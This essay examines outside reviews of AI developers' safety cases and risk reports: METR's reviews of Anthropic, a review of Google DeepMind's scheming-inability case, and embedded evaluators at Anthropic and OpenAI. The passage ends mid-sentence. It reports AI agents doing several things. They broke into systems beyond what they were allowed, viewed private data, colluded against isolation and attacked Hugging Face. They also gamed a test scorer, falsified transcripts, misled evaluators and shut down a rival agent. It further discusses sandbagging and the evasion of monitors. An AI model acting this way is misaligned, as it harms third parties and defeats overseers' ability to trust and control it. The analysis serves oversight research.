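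The review took nine weeks from start to publication. METR began on March 6 and sent a list of disagreements 19 days later, on March 25. Most of the time went to discussion, drafting and clearance. METR sent a draft on April 14 and submitted two final versions on April 27, and the review was published on May 8, about three months after the model's release. By May, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply.

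It is unclear whether Anthropic corrected the sentence. METR wrote its updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would, and says in its summary only that it expects the change. METR promised a further review if the new public version contained anything that materially altered its opinion. Its list of posts up to November 2026 includes no such review, but that would be true whether Anthropic made the expected correction or did nothing. The updated review left out the issue, which made the report look better than it was at the time. The original review, which METR tells people to read, still includes the issue.

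### Counting the corrections

An earlier version of METR's October review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The table also gives the figures for the other two reviews.

| Review | Drop in issues | Issues left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 minor, 3 significant (net) | 9 minor, 3 significant |
| March 2026 | 6 minor, 2 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |
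| May 2026 | 1 minor, 1 significant (corrections expected) | 3 minor, 4 significant |

In October the number of issues fell from 23 to 12, or by just under half. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues had gone, and the drop can't be read as a response rate. If three were new, for example, 14 of the original 23 had gone, or about 61%.

Anthropic also dealt with some of METR's points by talking or writing to METR, so an issue could leave the list without any improvement in the public report. Sometimes there may have been no flaw to fix. In March, METR suggested that Anthropic check whether the model wrote out its reasoning when it decided to cheat on certain impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped the point. Counting resolved issues also gives a new experiment the same weight as a reworded sentence.

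The falls were smaller in the later reviews, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. The circumstances also differed, because in October METR was commenting on an unpublished draft, while in May it was asking Anthropic to correct a published report, which is more embarrassing than revising a draft. The table doesn't show what share of flaws METR detected, because any it overlooked appear in neither column.

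The three reviews also did not test whether Anthropic would change a decision about a model, because the models were already in use and METR agreed with the main conclusion each time. Anthropic showed that it would rewrite an argument at a reviewer's request, but delaying a release or restricting a model would be a much bigger concession.

### Who decides on a review, and who owes an answer

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced risk reports in February 2026, to be published every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, quotes the policy's wording on outside review: Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of the reports. That wording sets no date for a review, lets Anthropic choose the reviewer, and does not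 require it to respond to the findings. Mowshowitz reads the whole policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, and thinks it rests on trust.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, could also request a review of the August 2026 report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections of the August report anyway.

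Anthropic answered METR at length, in writing and in calls, and revised its sabotage reports. That is a fair amount of what Longino means by uptake. Pettit would be less satisfied, because the arrangement depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

The publication terms illustrate his concern. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic could cut sensitive information and veto publication. It never used the veto. In May it cut nothing, and in March METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 had been trained. METR could disclose that cuts had been made and discuss the review publicly while it was under way, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. Still, a reviewer has a reason to soften its findings if it knows the developer can block publication, and outsiders have only METR's word that it did not. METR said in May that it wanted future agreements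 to allow redactions but no general veto.

The veto still applied in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and a METR team has worked inside the company under those terms since October. Anthropic cut nothing from the review, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the publication check.

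METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, was conducted under different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also had far more access this time, including to a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data.

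Anthropic used its right to redact. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, responded publicly the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's accompanying study of AI research at Anthropic, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster. A duty to answer would require this kind of explanation, but nobody outside Anthropic could overrule him.

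### Whether later events tested the conclusions

The models that METR reviewed have not caused a catastrophe, but that is very weak evidence that the risk was very low. Even if the true risk had been 1%, the chance of no catastrophe would have been 99%. By the Kemeny and Oppenheim formula, this outcome supports a negligible risk over a 1% risk with a weight of only about 0.005. Later events are better evidence about METR's criticisms of the arguments.

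In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's computer in January, before METR's March review. The breach happened during a cybersecurity test that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026), the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic's first search of its records missed the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

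The incident supports METR's suspicion that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that nobody had caught, but it does not refute METR's conclusion about the model. Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to leave the exercise and appears to have treated the machine as part of the test, so Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about three others it had disclosed. The incident also weakens one of METR's reasons for being more confident in March, which was that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This incident happened in testing, not public use, but nobody noticed it for about seven months, which is a reason to be careful about treating a lack of known incidents as evidence.

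Anthropic's own rating is a more indirect test. The Japanese news site ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In controlled experiments, Claude Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival AI agent. The new rating covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, so the February rating may have been right for Opus 4.6. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's October review as questioning the methodology but again affirming that the risk was low.

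METR's objection about automated research has held up best. In May it had warned that AI could speed up research long before it replaced researchers. Six months later, after an 11-week investigation, METR reported that this was happening at Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. The speed-up came while human researchers were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants, a possibility the February argument had left open. Because the models behind the speed-up were newer than Opus 4.6, METR could have been right both that the argument had a gap and that the risk was low in February.

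Anthropic had meanwhile updated its threshold for automated AI research, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), though it is unclear whether METR's criticism influenced the change. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

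This disagreement matters more than the earlier ones about survey design because it concerns whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold it set for itself. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to its policy.

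## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

METR could question Anthropic's staff and comment on a risk report before the public saw it, but most outsiders have to work from what a developer publishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this second kind. It examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025 and applied to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. They relied on public documents, except that Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

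The review was openly adversarial. The team followed the advice of Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases mentioned earlier, and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

### The safety case

Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way, even if it had bad aims. They therefore did not have to show that its aims were good, which is much harder. Their argument has two premises:

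1. To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight without being caught, and situational awareness is its ability to learn and use facts about itself and its surroundings. The stealth requirement rests on the premise that companies already watch their employees, for example through code review and security monitoring, well enough to stop all but the most skilled from doing serious sabotage. If a company watches its AI systems equally well, a scheming model would need the same skill.

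For the second premise, Google DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a personal assistant with secret instructions to make the user miss an important meeting. It has to read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it and then remove the record of the deletion from a log. Models sometimes deleted the email but almost never replied or cleaned up the log. The human participants always completed the first three steps and often remembered to clean up the log. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests.

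If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The second premise holds even if the model has one of the two abilities, so it fails only if the stealth and awareness results are both misleading. If each set of results independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that both are is only 4%. The first premise has no such backup. If it is 80% likely to be true, the argument has about a 77% chance of being sound, and further testing for stealth or awareness could not raise that above 80%.

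### What Assurance 2.0 asks for

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which also supplied the account of defeaters and the formula for weighing evidence described earlier. A safety case written this way breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. It must explain why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one, and why each piece of evidence supports its claim. For example, a test score does not support the claim that a model is bad at hiding until somebody has argued that the test measures hiding and that the result is robust. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had often attached evidence to a claim without such an argument.

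The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. An author who accepts a remaining doubt must assess the risk it poses and explain why that risk is acceptable. METR's reviews of Anthropic were less strict on this point.

Robin Bloomfield, one of the two inventors of Assurance 2.0, helped design and write the review, so its favourable account of how well the method worked is not an independent test.

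### Scope, system and routes to harm

The reviewers started with the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Elsewhere in their paper, Phuong and colleagues discuss only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They objected that the evidence did not support the broader claim.

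The reviewers also could not find a definition of severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The paper also did not explain whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run services such as Search and Android.

Next, the team mapped the system's eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve the work. Google DeepMind had mainly tested one of them, the language model. In everyday use, a prompt or a stored memory could give the model information that it had failed to find on its own in a test. A low score for situational awareness might therefore be weak evidence of what the whole system could do.

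Barrett and colleagues worked out four routes to severe harm. In one, a model that helps maintain Google DeepMind's safety tools inserts a small fault, such as a search pattern that skips certain files, and a more capable successor exploits the gap months later. In another, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access. The assistant changes a rate limit, a colleague approves the change, and parts of Google Cloud fail under normal load. Stealth and awareness might make the second disaster more likely, but the reviewers considered neither necessary. They rated such scenarios as moderately plausible, based on discussion within the team rather than measured frequencies.

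### Twenty defeaters

Two members then searched the argument for defeaters. Each took one branch and afterwards criticized the other's work. The published list has 20 entries, and the reviewers mark 10 of them as already noted by Google DeepMind. For example, Phuong and colleagues had admitted that AI systems might act too fast for human overseers and that the paper's human comparison groups were small and noisy.

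External reviewers may therefore detect fewer new problems than a long list of objections suggests, at least when the developer has been candid. For those ten, the problem was Google DeepMind's response after detection. It called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future anyway, and it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. The case is therefore incomplete under the rules of Assurance 2.0.

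The new entries include some of the most damaging objections, such as that prompts and tools can supply the missing awareness. When team members pooled their notes from a first, unstructured reading, they had already spotted many of their eventual concerns, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering had noticed more. A few experienced people might therefore find many of the same problems in much less than four person-months. Like METR's reviews, this one gives no detection rate.

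### Can accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

One defeater concerns a claim that the first premise depends on. Google DeepMind's diagram of the argument includes the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" and cites threat modelling and examples in support. The reviewers looked for these in the paper and found only a short comparison between AI systems and employees.

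The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone needing skill at hiding it.

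Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage met that threshold but might not meet Google DeepMind's standard. In a separate paper, the company had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but did not set an exact threshold.

If the outage counts, the claim about humans is false as written, because it makes no exception for mistakes. Google DeepMind could easily exclude mistakes by saying that people under ordinary oversight cannot *deliberately* cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.

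It does weaken it, however. Code reviewers examine the change and can only guess at its author's motives. A saboteur who knew which fault to plant could have submitted the same update as CrowdStrike's engineers and called it a mistake afterwards. Covering up the evidence, which the missed-meeting test measures, would hardly have mattered, because the update did its damage as soon as it went out.

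A saboteur, however, faces a difficulty that careless engineers do not. Software companies make enormous numbers of changes, and the disasters people remember are the rare ones that got through. A saboteur has to pick a fault in advance that will both escape notice and do great damage. Suppose the checks stop 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous changes. Someone with one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, which is roughly consistent with Google DeepMind's premise. But a model that made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, provided that its failures looked like ordinary bugs and nobody grew suspicious. Google DeepMind had itself noted that AI agents may get more opportunities than humans and so need less stealth, which weakens the repaired premise more than either accident does.

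The reviewers mention a better example in an appendix. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, concealed unauthorized bets with fictitious trades. He deliberately deceived his supervisors, even if he did not mean to ruin the bank, and ordinary oversight failed to stop him in time. Google DeepMind could answer that Kerviel was one of the exceptionally skilled few. It would then need a measure of skill other than success at evading oversight, because otherwise no example could count against the premise.

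Barrett and colleagues claimed only that the accidents cast doubt on the premise, which is about right. They suggested that Google DeepMind settle the matter by providing evidence of how well its reviewers and monitors perform when something is trying to get past them.

### How much the tests show

Two reviewers also weighed the test results as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They used verbal grades ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They decided against publishing numbers because the probabilities would have been subjective and the tests overlapped.

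The overlap is worst in the tests of situational awareness. Nine of the eleven require the same insight, that the model cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed nine. If a model that lacks situational awareness were twice as likely to fail each test as one that has it (an invented figure), nine independent failures would multiply the odds that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks it by 512. If the nine amount to only three distinct failures, the odds would be multiplied by 8.

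A model that fully understands its situation might also fail because it gives up too soon or handles software tools badly. The reviewers thought the most important of the five stealth tests were the missed-meeting test and one in which the model had to slip forbidden content past an automated monitor. Another test, in which the model steers a person towards a bad decision, measures persuasion at least as much as stealth.

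For both abilities, the reviewers concluded that the results moderately confirm the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the behaviour tested for. The results only weakly confirm the claim that matters for deployment, which is that the model lacks the ability it would need to do harm in real use. Apollo Research reported a similar problem in July 2025, when its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict results on its tests for scheming.

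Weak confirmation still gives the safety case some support, and the reviewers did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to look at it from several angles, but that the grades were not directly useful.

### Three counter-cases

A list of defeaters shows where an argument might fail, but it doesn't rank the possible failures or explain how they combine. The team built three counter-cases to do this. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It does not have to prove that the system is dangerous.

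- **The evaluations cannot carry the claim.** A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and Google DeepMind had not ruled this out. The reviewers add that testing a system from the outside cannot establish the very low failure rates, around one in a billion, that engineers demand where a failure could be catastrophic.
- **Human oversight may not be strong enough.** Google DeepMind had not described who reviews the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could switch it off. AI systems can produce more output than people can check. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.
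- **Testing the product is not enough.** An airline regulator would also want to know how a manufacturer controls changes to its designs and whether its staff can report problems freely. The safety case offers no comparable evidence about Google DeepMind as an organization, or about whether anyone had checked the testing software itself.

The second criticism is the strongest, because it challenges the premise that has no backup and partly relies on Google DeepMind's own data. The demand for a one-in-a-billion failure rate is less helpful. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, so every current AI safety case based on testing would fail, good or bad. The third criticism concerns a process missing from a research paper, but that process may still exist inside the company, and only a reviewer with private access could find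 out.

The first counter-case also shows a weakness of the method. The reviewers treat any one of its six sub-arguments as sufficient if it is strong enough. If each had an independent 30% chance of being fatal, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. A reviewer can therefore build an imposing counter-case out of doubtful objections, particularly if they overlap, as they do here where sandbagging features in more than one of the six. The reviewers left their detailed diagrams of two counter-cases out of the paper to save space, which makes it harder for others to check how the objections fit together.

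### One round, a year late

The exchange stopped after the reviewers' first response. The reviewers write that in a closer collaboration, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks. Instead, they spent part of their time reconstructing material that Google DeepMind may already have had.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, the model's official summary, cites the case, but it might equally have been a research exercise. The case appeared over a month after the release date of March 25, 2025, given in *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, though the company could have run the tests earlier. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind called its misalignment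 thresholds exploratory and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. A flaw in the case might therefore not have affected any decision.

The review is dated April 27, 2026, about 13 months after the model's release. Phuong and colleagues had claimed only that their argument would hold for immediate successors within four months, so it had expired by its own terms long before the review was published. By then, Google had moved on to newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers one of them, repeats the premise about top human-level stealth and reports scores of three out of eleven for situational awareness and one out of four for stealth.

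Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied to the review publicly, but it changed its approach ten days before the review came out. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, introduces a new warning level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms" and has enough awareness of its deployment that the company cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. This is a much lower bar than top human-level stealth, and the reviewers also recommended a lower bar.

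It is unknown whether the reviewers influenced the change. Google DeepMind had a chance to see their draft, but it had noted several of the relevant defeaters a year earlier and could have reached the same conclusion on its own. The new level leaves other objections unresolved. A model must still have both abilities to reach it, although the reviewers argued that one could be enough, and a model below every threshold still counts as an acceptable risk. A model that reaches the new level gets periodic risk assessments, but the company requires a full safety case only at higher levels, and its own governance bodies decide whether the risk is acceptable.

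### The price of publishing

Barrett and colleagues worried that their criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. They tried to keep it constructive, thanked Google DeepMind for its openness and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They also recommended that any safety case supporting a release name the company as its author instead of individual employees, since people find it uncomfortable to receive such criticism personally.

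The worry is reasonable, because a developer that publishes a vague summary gives reviewers nothing specific to criticize. Google's disclosures were uneven even before the review came out. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google reported gains on its misalignment tests for that model without giving details. But disclosing little can also draw criticism. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), politicians criticized the company in August 2025 for its late and minimal Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

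## Reviewers working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case spent part of its time reconstructing things the company may already have written down. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside reviewers work on their premises instead. These embedded reviewers have access close to an employee's and can examine things that no published document describes, which should raise the detection rate. But the company supplies the data and usually has some say over what the reviewers may publish.

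### A pilot with four developers

METR moved towards this arrangement in a pilot that began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report, over which the companies had no right of approval.

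METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, made its own argument about whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not review any company's safety case. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months.

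METR assessed each company over a fixed period instead of waiting for a model's release. This suits dangers from internal use, which can arise before the public sees a model. But such an assessment isn't tied to any particular decision, so a bad finding does not automatically delay a launch.

METR openly described the concessions it made to get the companies to take part. A company could leave the pilot silently for any reason until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. The companies could also redact or anonymize their own non-public information. METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction.

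METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not defend well and that mattered little to its conclusions. Most careful authors would do the same. Its decision not to invite comparisons between the companies has a bigger downside, because a company has a reason to improve when the public can see that a rival monitors its agents better. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers.

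The better publication terms did not extend to METR's other work. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

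*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

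OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, starting on July 29, then asked them back twice to address unanswered questions, for a total of six days. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit.

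Cotra said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood the complex way the agents had organized themselves only on the last day. If the investigators had left after two days, they would probably have published a much poorer account, and readers would have had no way to tell. A right to request missing data and return for it may therefore be as important as the first invitation.

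Even six days was far too little time to read the transcripts OpenAI shared, since there were over a thousand and many were extremely long. Three people would have had to read more than 55 each per day, even if they had received all the transcripts at the start. The reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

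Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it, and their code words confused it. Greenblatt said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that they never noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but were "not confident we would have detected it". Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thinks that will probably change with future models.

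A second reviewer adds little when it shares the first one's blind spots, and a model reviewing the conduct of its own copies is an extreme case. Another developer's model would have been more independent, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system process its confidential logs.

The investigation was also narrow, mostly covering July 7 to 13 of an incident that lasted about two months. Its terms excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this compromise was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was dealing with it.

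OpenAI's planned fixes were also out of scope, so the investigators could establish what had gone wrong but not whether the company was correcting it. METR had wanted a broader scope and, just before the first visit, published a proposal for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR estimated that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

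OpenAI published its own 38-page report alongside the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI's report covered the full two months in less depth. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. It could redact any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms, and the investigators wrote that any redaction important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Reuters adds that they worried about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. The published findings were still very embarrassing for OpenAI, so the worry can't have softened them much.

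The company called the collaboration an important precedent and promised to use what it learned to support later investigations. In October, METR said that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### Three dismissals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers bring outside evaluators into their companies. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

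Two of the employees OpenAI fired linked their dismissal to their contact with outside reviewers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes both. Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing.

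*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a longer version of Korbak's post, in which he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Wang's account is different. She wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. But she drew the same lesson for her former colleagues, that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

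OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It says an internal investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has given no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a version from *The Wall Street Journal* that is closer to Balesni's and Korbak's. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had parted with the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

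Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to reviewers may also tell them more than company policy allows. The effect on later reviews depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. An employee who doesn't know what the company allows has good reason to tell reviewers less, even about matters OpenAI would have been willing to share. In their letter to the company, the three wrote that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

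### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". According to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

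Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator with an employee's access could do as much damage as a dishonest employee. METR tries to prevent leaks by sorting confidential information into six levels, from public to accessible only within a small internal group (METR, 2026). But in August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

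Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks AI companies can solve the problem because makers of aircraft and nuclear systems also have intellectual property and already let outsiders in. Frontier AI has an added difficulty, since the facts a company most wants to keep from competitors, such as how it trained a model, may also be the ones a reviewer needs to judge the risk. METR's pilot, which covered four companies, would also be harder to repeat if every company banned its reviewers from working for another company at the same time.

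More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the highest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

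| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval, but redactions that the evaluator may dispute in public | None announced |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

Anthropic could block publication of METR's earlier reviews at the company altogether, but it gave up its veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic may still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld material.

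The narrower rule still needs to be tested. Anthropic cut commercial details from METR's November study that are not in the categories Reuters lists, but that study had broader redaction terms, so it does not show whether the company will keep to the shorter list when it has commercially valuable information to protect.

The weakest review terms apply to some of the gravest risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. There are good reasons to be careful with such material, but Anthropic could have asked for a right to redact only dangerous technical details instead of a general right of approval, which covers far more. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

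UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. After the events at OpenAI, this encouragement could matter as much as access to the computers, because staff often know which records a reviewer should ask for. According to the article, Anthropic also compares METR's team to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.

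The comparison is generous to Anthropic. A regulator chooses a bank's inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the company had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had worked with it on earlier models. The terms that Reuters describes cover access and publication, but do not require Anthropic to answer a finding or act on it.

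### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for a first phase of assessments, which it also presented as support for its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the American president and leading AI companies. Its four assessors have separate tasks:

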